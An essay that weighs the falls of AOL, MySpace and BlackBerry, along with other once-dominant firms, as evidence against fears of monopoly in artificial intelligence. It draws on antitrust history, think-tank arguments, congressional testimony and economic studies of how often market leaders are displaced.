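# AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry as evidence against fears of AI monopoly

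## What happened to AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry

The technology businesses AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry led their markets in the 2000s but had lost that lead by 2012. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and other market-oriented writers cite them as a reason to distrust predictions that a few companies will gain a lasting monopoly over artificial intelligence. The strength of this evidence depends first on what happened to the three businesses and on whether anyone had called them monopolies.

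*Creative destruction* is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for new products and firms displacing established ones. A *network effect* exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it; a telephone is no use to the only person who owns one. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street adds cost without adding customers. A network effect does not prove that a market is a natural monopoly, though writers often treat it as proof, because it concerns a product's value to users rather than the cost of supplying it.

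### AOL

America Online (AOL) sold dial-up internet access, which ran over ordinary telephone lines, along with its own e-mail, chat and news pages. Two US agencies studied the company closely in 2000, when it was trying to buy the media group Time Warner. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and cable services, put AOL's dial-up business at about five times the size of its nearest competitor's and noted that members spent some 85% of their time inside AOL's own pages. In *America Online, Inc., and Time Warner Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2000), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, counted more than 25 million members and called AOL dominant in dial-up.

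AOL's prices also suggest that fears about its strength had some basis. In April 1998 AOL raised its unlimited plan from $19.95 to $21.95 a month, more than many providers charged, and several of them had no plans to follow, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *America Online Hikes Monthly Fee*. AOL had 11 million members then. By May 2001, when it announced a further rise to $23.90, it had 29 million, according to News On 6's *AOL to increase price of unlimited use plan by $1.95* (2001). A company that charges more than its rivals and keeps growing has some power over its market.

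On January 10, 2000, AOL announced that it would buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, HBO, Warner Bros. and the country's second-largest cable television system. Reports of the deal's size range from $106 billion to $350 billion because they measure different things at different dates. *That's AOL folks…* (Johnson, 2000) valued the shares on offer at $164.75 billion, using AOL's price before the announcement, and the deal at $181.95 billion including Time Warner's debt. *AOL Buys Time Warner for $162 billion* (ABC News) used AOL's slightly lower share price later that day. The $350 billion was the expected market value of the two companies together, not the purchase price. Because AOL was paying in shares at a fixed ratio, the deal's value then fell with AOL's stock, to $111 billion in *AOL, Time Warner gets OK* (CNNfn, 2000) and $106 billion a month later in *FCC Approves AOL / Time Warner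 Merger* (PBS NewsHour, 2001). *Time Warner to spin off AOL as separate company* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) gives $147 billion, which is probably the purchase price that the merged company recorded in its accounts.

Thierer (2009), in *A Brief History of Media Merger Hysteria*, collected the best-known warnings about the merger. The columnist Norman Solomon wrote of "new totalitarianisms", and Robert Scheer, a communications professor, wondered whether the merger represented "Big Brother". Both feared for the diversity of news and culture more than for the price of internet access. Investors also expected the merged company to be powerful, but they welcomed the prospect. Johnson quoted a Bear Stearns analyst who thought the alliance "unbeatable" if content was its purpose. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hurrah for Big Media!* (2000) recounted that Jack Shafer of the online magazine Slate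 dismissed the critics within days of the announcement, arguing that cheaper information processing weakens entrenched powers.

Regulators had a narrower worry, about access to cable broadband. These faster connections were about to replace dial-up, and the merger would give the largest dial-up company its own cable network. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the FTC, said the fear was that the merged firm would deny competitors access to "this amazing new broadband technology". The agency therefore required the firm to open its cable network to competitors for five years. In its largest cable areas, Time Warner had to offer the service of EarthLink, the second-largest internet provider, before it could offer AOL's, and then sign up at least two more outside providers within 90 days. The order also barred the company from interfering with those providers' content.

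The FCC added a condition about instant messaging. AOL had the largest messaging service and blocked rivals' attempts to connect to it. The FCC feared that AOL would extend this lead to video messaging on Time Warner's cable lines. It therefore barred the merged company from offering advanced video features on those lines until the company adopted a common standard that let other services connect, signed contracts to connect with competitors, or showed that circumstances had changed.

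Later accounts often overstate this condition. *A Lesson for Today's Tech Trustbusters* (Hazlett, 2020) attributes it to the FTC rather than the FCC and wrongly implies that it opened AOL's existing messenger to other services. *Network effects and merger analysis*, by Faulhaber, who had advised the FCC on the merger, describes a rule that covered only future generations of the service. *IM Providers See Little Impact from FCC Rules* (Carlson, 2001) reported that rival messaging companies expected little from the condition at the time.

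The condition was due to expire in January 2006, but AOL asked for its removal in April 2003 and the FCC agreed that July. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) rested largely on market shares that AOL had submitted:

| Date | AOL's share of instant messaging |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% |
| March 2000 | 75.3% |
| December 2000 | 61.5% |
| February 2003 | 58.5% |

Two commissioners dissented. They pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined.

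Whether the condition did any good is still disputed. In *Interop*, the law scholars John Palfrey and Urs Gasser credit the FCC with cutting AOL's share. Thierer disagreed in a 2012 review of the book, collected in the AOL archive of the blog Technology Liberation Front (2022). He credited well-funded competing services from Yahoo and Microsoft, and programs such as Trillian, which let people see several messaging accounts in one place. The dates favour Thierer, since AOL's share fell by 38.5 percentage points before the condition existed and by three points in the two years after it. Yahoo and Microsoft both launched their messengers in the summer of 1999, which accounts for the steepest part of the drop.

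AOL may have behaved more mildly during 2000 because regulators were watching, though the FCC found that it kept blocking outsiders. There is less evidence for Thierer's further claim that the rule probably did nothing except hobble AOL. The rule did keep AOL from offering video chat over its own cable lines while Yahoo and Microsoft were already offering video chat. But AOL was free of the restriction from 2003, when it had more than twice Microsoft's share, and it still lost. According to Hazlett, its messenger finally lost out to texting, Skype, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and other services, none of which connected to it. AOL closed the messenger in 2017.

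AOL's main business declined sooner, as customers moved to high-speed access. The FCC's 2001 order had described that coming move as a threat to AOL that predated the merger. In 2000 AOL's subscribers outnumbered all US broadband customers three to one; by 2006, Hazlett calculates, broadband customers outnumbered AOL's subscribers five to one. Free e-mail and open web portals from Yahoo, Google and others removed another reason to pay for AOL, which kept charging for e-mail until 2006, as Scientific American noted in *Convergence of old and new media remained elusive*.

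AOL's dial-up subscribers fell by four fifths in seven years, from a peak of 26.7 million in 2002 to 5.4 million in the third quarter of 2009, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You've got a new future* (2009). (The figure of 29 million for 2001 probably included subscribers abroad.) The remaining subscribers paid $18.54 a month on average and still supplied 43% of AOL's revenue. After write-downs of nearly $100 billion in 2002 and 2003, Time Warner spun off AOL in December 2009, giving shareholders one AOL share for every eleven Time Warner shares they held, according to AT&T's *Time Warner Corporate Actions*. The market valued the separate company at about $2.5 billion. The telephone company Verizon bought it in 2015 for about $4.4 billion, including some $300 million of debt, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Verizon's $4.4 billion deal for AOL sends AOL stock on a tear*.

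Hazlett concludes that the regulators' remedies were "ineffective and even irrelevant", and he has a point, since EarthLink faded along with AOL and the companies that owned the cable and telephone networks took over selling internet access. But the open-access order was in force for most of the years when broadband overtook dial-up. AOL's decline is good evidence that its hold on dial-up could not last, though weaker evidence of what the merged company would have done with its cable lines if regulators had not set terms.

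### MySpace

MySpace was a social network where people made pages about themselves and linked them to their friends' pages. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp. bought it in 2005 for $580 million. MySpace grew to more than 102 million members, which made it the world's largest social network, according to MIT Technology Review's *How MySpace Is Antisocial*.

The case that people thought MySpace unbeatable rests almost entirely on two articles from early 2007. John Barrett, research director at the market research firm Parks Associates, wrote the first, TechNewsWorld's *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly*. His argument was about network effects and user effort, rather than the costs that "natural monopoly" usually refers to. He reasoned that several instant-messaging services could survive side by side because switching between free programs is only a small nuisance. But social network users must list their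 friends and write about themselves, so he thought they would find it a burden to keep up two pages and would settle on one site.

Barrett relied on a survey his firm ran in August 2006. Only MySpace had many users who used no other network. On Yahoo's network, 70% of users also used other sites, particularly MySpace, and the same was true of Facebook's users. Barrett inferred that MySpace's competitors would stay on the edge of the market. He was writing about business prospects and set aside the question of government intervention.

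The same survey supports the opposite reading. If most Facebook users in 2006 already kept a second page elsewhere, keeping two was not much of a burden, and people could move over gradually without first leaving their friends behind. The FCC had reasoned the same way about messaging in 2003, when it treated the number of people using several services as a sign that AOL's customers were not locked in. Barrett had measured the network effect reasonably well but misjudged how hard it was to belong to two networks at once.

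In February 2007, the Guardian published Victor Keegan's column "Will MySpace ever lose its monopoly?". According to Boing Boing's *Facebook deathwatch* (2018), Keegan described the barriers that protected MySpace and judged each possible challenger inadequate. He did not include Facebook, which was then three years old, among the challengers.

Other people saw the change coming that same year. *Facebook*, a July 2007 post on a Royal Holloway politics blog, raised the question of whether Facebook might become the third great monopoly of personal computing. By September, according to Lashinsky's *MySpace AND Facebook* (2007), it was a cliché among people in the know that MySpace was no longer cool and that Facebook had the momentum. He quoted a record executive whose focus group of recent college graduates had declared MySpace "over". The graduates also doubted that Facebook would stay cool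 for long, and Lashinsky expected most of the people over 30 then discovering it to drift away. The belief that MySpace was unbeatable was therefore one of several views in 2007, and it was out of fashion within months. Lashinsky and the graduates recognized MySpace's weakness but also misjudged how long Facebook would last.

News Corp. sold MySpace in June 2011 for $35 million, about 6% of what it had paid. The sale came less than four and a half years after Barrett's article.

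### BlackBerry

Research In Motion, a Canadian company, made the BlackBerry, a phone with a small keyboard that office workers used for e-mail. In June 2012 Thierer wrote on the Technology Liberation Front that the company had once held more than half of the American smartphone market but now had less than 10%, and that its share was still falling. This collapse took about five years from the June 2007 release of Apple's iPhone, which replaced the BlackBerry along with phones running Google's Android software. Two months before the iPhone's release, Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that it would win a significant share, a remark that Manne and Stapp (2019) reprint in *This Too Shall Pass*.

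Fears of a BlackBerry monopoly are much harder to find. Thierer's own posts usually name BlackBerry as one of four companies, with Palm, Nokia and Motorola, that dominated mobile phones in the middle of the decade. Manne and Stapp set out to show that failed predictions of unassailable monopoly are common, but they list none about BlackBerry, though one would have helped their case. Their example from the phone business is about Nokia. In a November 2007 headline, Forbes asked whether anyone could catch "the cell phone king". Their article does mention BlackBerry, but as an example of a different kind of mistake, in which a BBC writer advised readers in March 2012 to be skeptical of forecasts of its doom.

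BlackBerry's share of smartphones in one country was above one half, large enough to interest an antitrust lawyer, and it lost nearly all of that share in a few years. Nokia, however, was the bigger name in phones at the time. BlackBerry's history shows how quickly a leading firm can fall, but it doesn't count as a false monopoly scare unless someone finds evidence that people feared a BlackBerry monopoly.

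## The argument from fallen giants and its application to AI

Writers who cite AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry against fears of monopoly usually argue that forecasts of lasting dominance in digital markets have often failed, and that new technology and new competitors ended these companies' dominance with little help from regulators. They usually conclude that governments should wait for proof of harm. They therefore prefer *ex post* enforcement, such as an antitrust case over something a company has done, to *ex ante* rules, which bind companies before anyone has shown harm.

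One can accept the record of failed forecasts and still reject the policy. If nobody can tell which leading firms will last, predicting that a leader will fall is no more reliable than predicting that it will stay on top. The history supports the policy only if there is also reason to expect leaders to lose their position without intervention, and to think that regulating unnecessarily does more harm than waiting too long.

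### Schumpeter's mechanism

The reason to expect leaders to fall comes from Joseph Schumpeter, who thought the competition that matters most over time comes from new products, new technologies and new kinds of organization. Textbooks instead describe competition among similar firms that sell much the same product. In a passage that Thierer quoted on the Technology Liberation Front in April 2012, Schumpeter wrote that competition from such innovations strikes established firms at "their foundations and their very lives", while ordinary competition only reduces their profits.

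In rough outline, a company with a much better product wins most of a market and for a while earns unusually high profits, which attract challengers hoping for the same temporary market power. A challenger seldom wins by copying the leader, which already has the customers and the lower costs, so it looks for a product different enough to make those advantages matter less. If it succeeds, it takes over the leader's position and becomes the next target. Schumpeter added that the threat "disciplines before it attacks", meaning that a leader that expects a challenger has reason to keep improving even while it has no competitor of its own size.

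Thierer concluded from this that a company's present market share is a poor guide to its future, and that when a government takes away a leader's gains, it also removes the reward that attracts challengers.

Benedict Evans, then at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a more exact version of the argument, which Manne and Stapp quote. He wrote that people who think a technology monopoly has an uncrossable moat are generally right, but that eventually "the castle becomes irrelevant". IBM still dominates mainframes and Microsoft still dominates operating systems for personal computers, but neither product is now a way to dominate technology as a whole. Evans's version fits the record better than a story of toppled monopolists, though it is less reassuring for customers, since a bank that needs a mainframe still has to deal with IBM.

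### Thierer's versions, 2012 to 2021

In the April 2012 essay where he quoted Schumpeter, Thierer listed AOL, MySpace and Palm among companies "left in the dust" and called BlackBerry his favourite recent case. He set out the examples more fully that May, in an essay responding to some law professors who wanted the government to treat Google's search engine as a public utility. He wrote that MySpace had led social networking five years earlier, BlackBerry and three other phone makers had dominated mobile phones six to eight years earlier, and AOL had looked unassailable ten years earlier. He also cited Yahoo and AltaVista in search, and Microsoft. He argued that this record justified "patience and humility". He did not predict that Google would fall, and wrote that it was impossible to know.

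A month later, Thierer turned the history into a general theory in his review of Palfrey and Gasser's *Interop*. Palfrey and Gasser wanted governments to nudge companies toward the best level of interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. He replied that officials cannot know what that level is, and that continued experiments by companies and customers will almost always find better answers.

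Besides AOL's messenger, Thierer discussed smartphones and video game consoles. Nokia and Motorola had scoffed at the idea that Apple or Google could seriously compete in phones. He called this error a "static snapshot mentality", meaning judging a market by its present state and disregarding new entrants and technology. In consoles, Atari sold more than 30 million 2600s, yet its owner, Warner Communications, gave up the business in 1984 for no cash. Nintendo and Sega took the lead, and Sony and Microsoft later joined the leaders, although no major company's console ever worked with another's.

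The console history supports Thierer better than the AOL history does, because regulators did not set terms for the leading console maker. But it may not apply well to other markets. Console buyers choose again with each generation of machines, while someone switching social networks has to get friends to switch too.

By 2021 Thierer was using the same examples against antitrust law itself. In a video for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, he spoke of a "Hall of Fallen Giants", a phrase from a New York Times headline about BlackBerry. In an editorial for The Hill, *Open-ended antitrust is an innovation killer*, he cited the MySpace headlines, the phone makers and the AOL merger, and recalled a pundit's advice that Apple should "pull the plug on the iPhone". In the *Interop* review he had treated antitrust as the proper remedy once someone has clearly shown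 harm to consumers. Now he called heavy-handed antitrust a "wrecking ball" that governments should use only as a last resort, which was compatible with his earlier position but changed the emphasis.

Thierer's April 2012 essay also complicates the claim that regulators had little to do with the fall of past leaders. In it, he agreed with the journalist David Zeiler, who had called antitrust "clearly a major factor" in IBM's and Microsoft's loss of dominance. Thierer meant this as a warning that litigation makes companies too cautious to innovate, and he conceded that nobody can measure the effect. But if years in court did keep IBM and Microsoft from capturing new markets, antitrust helped the companies that displaced them.

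### Bourne's case studies and the 2019 timeline

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worked out the historical argument in more detail in 2019. He was answering Lina Khan, a lawyer who later chaired the FTC. Khan had argued that antitrust authorities should ask what a market will look like in future, because a company such as Amazon can serve customers well today while it undermines the competition that protects them tomorrow. Bourne took the features that supposedly make such dominance permanent and looked for earlier companies that had them. His six main cases are these:

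| Business | Feature that seemed to protect it | Position at or near its height | What displaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&P (groceries) | Buying power, low prices, sales data | More stores than the next four chains combined, 1935 | Large supermarkets and shopping centres |
| MySpace | Network effects | 73.4% of visits to social networks, early 2008 | Facebook |
| Nokia | Economies of scale | About 40% of mobile phones worldwide, 2007 | iPhone and Android phones |
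| Kodak | Control of film, cameras and processing | 90% of US film, 1976 | Digital cameras |
| Apple's iTunes | Tie to the iPod music player | 70% of US digital music sales, 2010 | Streaming services |
| Internet Explorer | Tie to Microsoft Windows | Almost 88% of web browsing, 2001 | Firefox, Safari and Chrome |

The MySpace figures are the best evidence for Thierer's complaint about snapshots, because someone who judged the company by its 2008 numbers would have seen it at its strongest. Its American audience peaked at 75.9 million visitors a month in December 2008. Facebook overtook it in the United States five months later, and by the end of 2009 MySpace's market share was 30%, by one estimate.

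The most serious failed forecast was about Internet Explorer, because it came from a researcher with a worked-out theory. In 2006 Pai-Ling Yin of Harvard Business School argued that companies built their websites for Internet Explorer because most people used it, which gave people a worse experience with other browsers. An interviewer asked whether new browsers would remain at a disadvantage even with better features. "Game over," she replied. By the end of 2019, according to the estimate Bourne used, Google's Chrome had about 64% of the market and Internet Explorer had 3%.

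Bourne credits Google's better product and Microsoft's complacency. But the US government had sued Microsoft in 1998 over its treatment of competing browsers, and a later settlement required the company to disclose technical information about its software for three years. Competition revived from about 2006. The case shows that Yin was wrong, but not how much the lawsuit contributed to the revival. Google also already had a large business it could use to promote Chrome, so the winner was not a small startup.

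Some of the other cases are weaker. A&P was the largest grocer but far from a monopoly, since the five biggest chains together had only about a quarter of the market in 1935. Apple lost its lead in music downloads and then built a streaming service that by March 2018 had slightly more American users than Spotify. Kodak did fall, but it had already made 94% of American film in the years up to 1920. Schumpeter thought people should judge capitalism over "decades or centuries", but Kodak's fall took so many decades that the digital camera came too late to help a customer who overpaid for film in 1950.

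Bourne concluded that people should treat predictions of lasting dominance with extreme skepticism, and that antitrust policy aimed at speculative future harm is likely to be "a fool's errand". But he allowed that today's companies can harm consumers, and that they might stay dominant because of their scale, data and acquisitions.

Manne and Stapp published a timeline the same year in reply to Tommaso Valletti, the European Commission's chief competition economist, who had complained that defenders of Google and Facebook "go on and on with that single example". They took him to mean MySpace, and listed episodes from eight markets. One of the more telling is from video rental, where the FTC blocked a merger between Blockbuster and Hollywood Video in March 2005. Netflix began streaming films less than two years later, and both chains were bankrupt by the end of 2010.

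The timeline answers the complaint that the argument rests on a single example. It also mixes fears of monopoly that proved wrong with business misjudgments, such as Steve Jobs's 2003 remark that the subscription model for music was "bankrupt". That is reasonable for Manne and Stapp's purpose, which is to show that regulators, academics and executives are all bad at predicting technology. But the timeline doesn't show how often forecasts of lasting dominance came true, and Manne and Stapp leave it to advocates of breaking up the companies to show that this time is different.

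### From the fallen companies to AI

In his writing on AI, Thierer still recommends the same policy but mostly leaves out the fallen companies. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he opposed government ownership of AI companies, including a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a 50% public stake in the large ones. He praised creative destruction and noted that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. But he did not name AOL, MySpace or BlackBerry, and the monopoly he feared was one the government would create by protecting its chosen firms. His main historical example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to deal with the board's problems, decided that only abolishing it would help consumers.

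Thierer's written statement to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and his opening remarks that day also contain no direct comparison with the fallen companies. He argued for a moratorium on state AI laws, relying instead on the success of the light regulation that Congress chose for the internet in the 1990s.

That September, Thierer (2025) told another subcommittee that conflicting state laws would do damage because AI systems have "strong economies of scale and network effects". People who fear an AI monopoly point to the same two features, so Thierer cannot easily deny that AI has them. He would have to argue, as Bourne does, that such features did not save MySpace or Nokia.

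The clearest link between the fallen companies and AI comes from a commentary that the Cato Institute published while Khan chaired the FTC. It quotes a tweet by Joseph Coniglio, who directs antitrust policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours technological growth. Coniglio asked readers to imagine predicting the internet's winners in 2000, when they might have bet on eBay, Yahoo and MySpace. The comparison is loose because MySpace did not exist until 2003, but that supports his point that the important companies may not have appeared yet. The commentary also cites the $4.7 billion that venture capitalists put into AI startups in February 2024 as a sign that investors did not think the winners had already been decided.

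Coniglio explained his view to a House subcommittee in April 2025 and summarized it in ITIF's *Antitrust and AI*. He called AI "the next gale of creative destruction" and found healthy competition in chips, cloud computing and foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that many products are built on. Thierer expects new firms to displace old ones, but Coniglio thinks each wave of technology leaves behind more companies with the size and motive to compete in the next. He therefore sees Google, Meta and Amazon as challengers in AI, alongside newer firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, competition can be strong even if none of the old leaders falls.

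The hearing transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), records related arguments from two other witnesses. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, said that 11 developers had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 and that prices for access to leading models had dropped by 80 or 90%. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, said that the technology giants planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year and that secure monopolists don't behave this way. Neither they nor Coniglio mentioned AOL, MySpace or BlackBerry in their spoken testimony.

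In 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* relied even less on history and more on current evidence. It argues that predictions of an AI monopoly have "outpaced the evidence", because several years of investigation and investment have not revealed lasting market power or clear harm to competition. The center, which also hosts the blog where Manne and Stapp published their timeline, proposed to keep checking that claim against developments in computing, models and data.

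This kind of evidence bears directly on AI, unlike the story of MySpace. But Thierer's objection to predicting a market's future from its current concentration applies equally to predicting it from current competition.

### The case for waiting

Thierer prefers ex post enforcement because of the limits of regulators as well as the strength of markets. In his view, regulators cannot foresee which products will matter. They are slow, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect, and they have little incentive to revise it. Rules can also protect the company they are supposed to restrain. Thierer argued on the Technology Liberation Front that treating one search engine as a public utility tends to entrench it and can make the belief in a natural monopoly "self-fulfilling". Chilson made a similar point about AI rules, whose compliance costs weigh most on small firms.

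Together these points support Thierer's view that wrongly imposing a rule is worse than wrongly leaving a monopoly alone. Competitors may eventually wear down a monopoly, but he thinks the damage from a mistaken rule is not easily reversed. He holds that laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already apply to other harms from AI.

Ex post enforcement can also be too slow. The government's antitrust suit against IBM lasted 13 years and ended in 1982 without a ruling against the company. Bourne and Melugin both cite the case as an example of waste, but it also shows that a company harmed by a monopolist could close long before a court helped it. Waiting is low-risk only if dominance is brief or harmless, and AOL's ability to raise prices while it grew suggests that dominance is not always harmless.

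Some injuries also have no remedy afterwards. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made this point in the hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), citing a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Such irreversible harm is a strong reason for safety rules, but it is less relevant to market power, where courts can at least award damages or break up a company.

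Existing antitrust law lets agencies stop a merger before it causes harm. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, gave the House Judiciary Committee the example of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which dropped its plan to buy the chip designer Arm after the FTC sued. Arm stayed independent because the FTC acted on a forecast of harm. Arm was worth $40 billion at the time of the deal and $114 billion on the morning of the hearing, though the rise proves little by itself because enthusiasm for AI lifted the value of many chip companies.

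Coniglio's position allows for this sort of enforcement. He opposed new antitrust laws for AI and thought it premature to worry about partnerships between large technology companies and AI startups. But he also rejected the idea that AI is so disruptive that antitrust hardly matters, and warned against assuming that markets correct themselves. In his account, the government sued Microsoft because the company was using its power to suppress the internet, the next wave of creative destruction. Melugin said innovation had largely made the same lawsuit moot. They disagree over whether a dominant company can block the challengers on whom Schumpeter's mechanism depends.

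## Whether dominant technology firms still fall

AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry show that a leading technology company can lose its market within a few years. They cannot show how often this happens, because a list of fallen companies leaves out those, such as Google, that people also thought unbeatable but that stayed on top. Thirteen years after Thierer's May 2012 essay about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) that Google was "still the dominant firm" in search.

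### Why a list gives no rate

If a leading firm had a 5% chance of losing its place each year, about 64 out of 100 such firms would fall within 20 years. At 10% a year, about 88 would. Either rate would produce a long list of fallen leaders, so nobody can work out the rate from the list alone.

Critics who point only to today's survivors make the same mistake in reverse. They usually name Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft because these firms are on top now. Facebook (now Meta) was a year old in 2005 and would have been on nobody's list. If someone had picked five leaders 20 years ago and all five had lasted, that would be strong evidence of a yearly risk below 5%, since at 5% the chance of all five lasting is only about 0.6%. But at the same 5% risk, 14 leaders would leave about five survivors on average after 20 years.

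A fair sample would start from a past date and include every firm that met a fixed test at the time, such as holding more than half of its market. A researcher would decide in advance what counts as falling, then follow all of the firms for the same number of years. IBM, for example, still dominates mainframes, as Evans pointed out, so whether it has fallen depends on the definition. Neither Bourne's cases nor Manne and Stapp's timeline meets this standard.

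### Measured rates of displacement

The closest thing to a fair sample comes from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, and his co-authors. They ranked the firms in each industry by sales and calculated how likely a firm in the top four was to have left that group four years later. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) reports that this risk rose for several decades from 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. The risk fell from over 20% to around 10%, according to Bessen's MIT Technology Review essay, *How technology is slowing innovation* (2022). At a constant 20% risk every four years, a top-four firm would have about a 33% chance of keeping its place for 20 years, compared with 59% at a constant 10% risk.

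This measure only loosely shows whether dominant technology firms fall. It counts a firm as displaced if it slips from fourth place to fifth, but not if it loses most of its customers and stays in third. It also covers many industries that have little to do with technology. For example, *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) reports that the four-year displacement rate among banks fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s.

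Bessen thinks dominant firms have become harder to displace mainly because of software they build for their own use, which runs against the expectation that new technology will unseat old leaders. Walmart's systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock as demand changes. To match them, a competitor would need the software, the data and a new way of organizing work all at once. A startup with a better idea may still fail to grow because it has no comparable system through which to sell it.

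The explanation also weakens the case for blaming takeovers. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) compared leading and second-tier firms on acquisitions, research spending, economies of scale and lobbying in *Declining Industrial Disruption*. Those gaps did not change as displacement fell, but the gap in software investment widened greatly. They concluded that the link between software investment and falling displacement appears to be causal, and that the problem does not call for the usual antitrust responses.

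Other economists explain the slowdown differently. Olmstead-Rumsey (2022), in *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown*, used patents to measure innovation and found that small firms' inventions were more incremental in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so challengers may have become weaker. EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) attributes the slowdown to knowledge spreading less readily from leaders to followers, so that followers lose hope of catching up and leaders try less hard. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) disputes the assumptions of the model behind this explanation and argues that a wider productivity gap between leaders and the rest can be beneficial.

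Other evidence suggests that large firms are less secure than this. A McKinsey study, described in the Financial Times article *Superstar companies also feel the threat of disruption*, found that about half of the top 10% of companies dropped out of that group in every business cycle. That turnover is high, but the top 10% is a much larger group than the top four, and the figure doesn't show whether turnover has slowed. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, compared companies' descriptions of their own technology with other firms' patents. Companies that were more exposed to displacement on this measure later lost profits, revenue and employees, so the creative destruction Schumpeter described still harms firms.

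Large firms may also last longer because they invent more. The very largest firms' share of novel patents, meaning those that combine technologies in new ways, fell until about 2000 and has since rebounded sharply, as Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*

The decline since 2000 therefore looks real. Its cause is unsettled, but it may partly be a return to normal. One measure of firms' persistence that Bennett describes peaked in the mid-1980s, fell until around 2000 and then rose again. Examples from around 2000, such as AltaVista and Yahoo, thus come from an unusually turbulent period. But dominance would still be far from permanent if leaders faced a 10% risk of being displaced every four years, because about two in five would fall within 20 years.

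### Co-opting challengers

Bessen's account leaves little room for dominant firms deliberately blocking challengers, but this is central to *Coopting Disruption*, by the law professors Mark Lemley of Stanford and Matthew Wansley of Cardozo. They observe that the five technology giants are all more than 20 years old, that each displaced earlier leaders, and that no company since has commercialized a new technology in a way that threatens them.

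They find this surprising, because large firms have well-known weaknesses as innovators. The most important is Arrow's replacement effect. A monopolist that releases a better product mainly takes sales from its own older product, so it gains less from the invention than a newcomer would. Middle managers also prefer improvements that please existing customers. At a camera company, for example, they would welcome a better camera but would not think of doing away with cameras.

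Lemley and Wansley argue that the giants have learned to make up for these weaknesses by co-opting the firms that might exploit them. A giant invests early in startups developing a promising technology, which gives it influence over them. It also controls data and networks that the startups need, and can give them more or less access. It seeks regulation that makes it harder for small firms to compete, a danger that Thierer and Chilson also warn about. If a startup still becomes a threat, the giant buys it and puts its people and technology to work on the giant's own products.

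Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 fits the last of these steps. Instagram was a two-year-old photo app with a social network attached, and Facebook already had almost 850 million monthly users, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The FTC allowed the purchase, then sued in 2020, alleging that Facebook had bought Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp to remove competitive threats.

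*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) reports survey figures showing that the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, while Instagram's share rose from 52% to 62%. Facebook the product lost much of its young audience, much as MySpace had, but the figures suggest that Facebook the company kept many of those users through Instagram. Nobody can know how large Instagram would have become on its own.

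Microsoft has funded OpenAI rather than buying it. It had invested more than $13 billion by the time of Google's first search trial, and it licenses OpenAI's models for its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant. Lemley and Wansley worry that a startup that depends on a giant through such a partnership will improve the giant's existing products instead of building something that could replace them.

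Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends the partnerships between platforms and AI developers as an efficient division of labour, in which the platform supplies money and computing infrastructure and the developer supplies expertise in building models. Few startups could raise that much capital or build that infrastructure alone, so the partnerships make entry easier. Developers also usually work with several platforms under non-exclusive agreements, which limits any one platform's power to shut out competitors. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage, and compares regulators who investigate before significant harm has appeared to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*.

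The findings of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the Google case mostly support Barnett on OpenAI. OpenAI had also made deals with Apple, T-Mobile and Yahoo, and had raised another $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the American chatbot market, while Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search company Perplexity together had about 5%. Any influence Microsoft had over OpenAI did not stop it from far outgrowing Copilot.

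But the same findings show that Google gave access selectively. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership that would let its models check their answers against search results. Google declined, though it agreed to supply search results to Meta for the same purpose. Google may have had ordinary commercial reasons, but a company that controls something its competitors need can help the ones it fears least. Barnett's division of labour describes well why the partnerships form, but it is less reassuring about what happens once a partner becomes a serious competitor.

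### A new leader or a less concentrated market

Barnett also lists fallen leaders, including Nokia and BlackBerry. He writes that people widely regarded both as unbeatable in the 2000s, but he cites a 2025 blog post, which doesn't show what people feared at the time. His list is more useful for showing that the winners were sometimes giants themselves. In office software, for example, Microsoft once led comfortably, but in a 2022 survey its share was 48% and Google's was 46%.

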